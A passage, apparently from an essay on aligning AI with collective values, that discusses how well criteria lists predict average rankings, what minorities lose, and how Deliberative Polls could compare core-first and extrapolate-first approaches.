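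This suggests a short list of compatible criteria can predict an average ranking about as well as a long, contradictory list. But the test can't show much about what minorities lose, because the average ranking already favours common views. Hitzig and colleagues themselves say the core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

Neither version predicts what anyone would think with better information, so this isn't a comparison of core-first with extrapolate-first either. Deliberative Polls could provide data for such a comparison, because they record the same people's opinions before and after they learn about an issue. To test core-first, researchers could find what participants agreed on beforehand and have a model reason from that core with the briefing materials. To test extrapolate-first, they could have a model predict how each participant would respond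 to the same materials, then look for agreement among the predictions. They could then compare both results with what the participants agreed on after deliberating.
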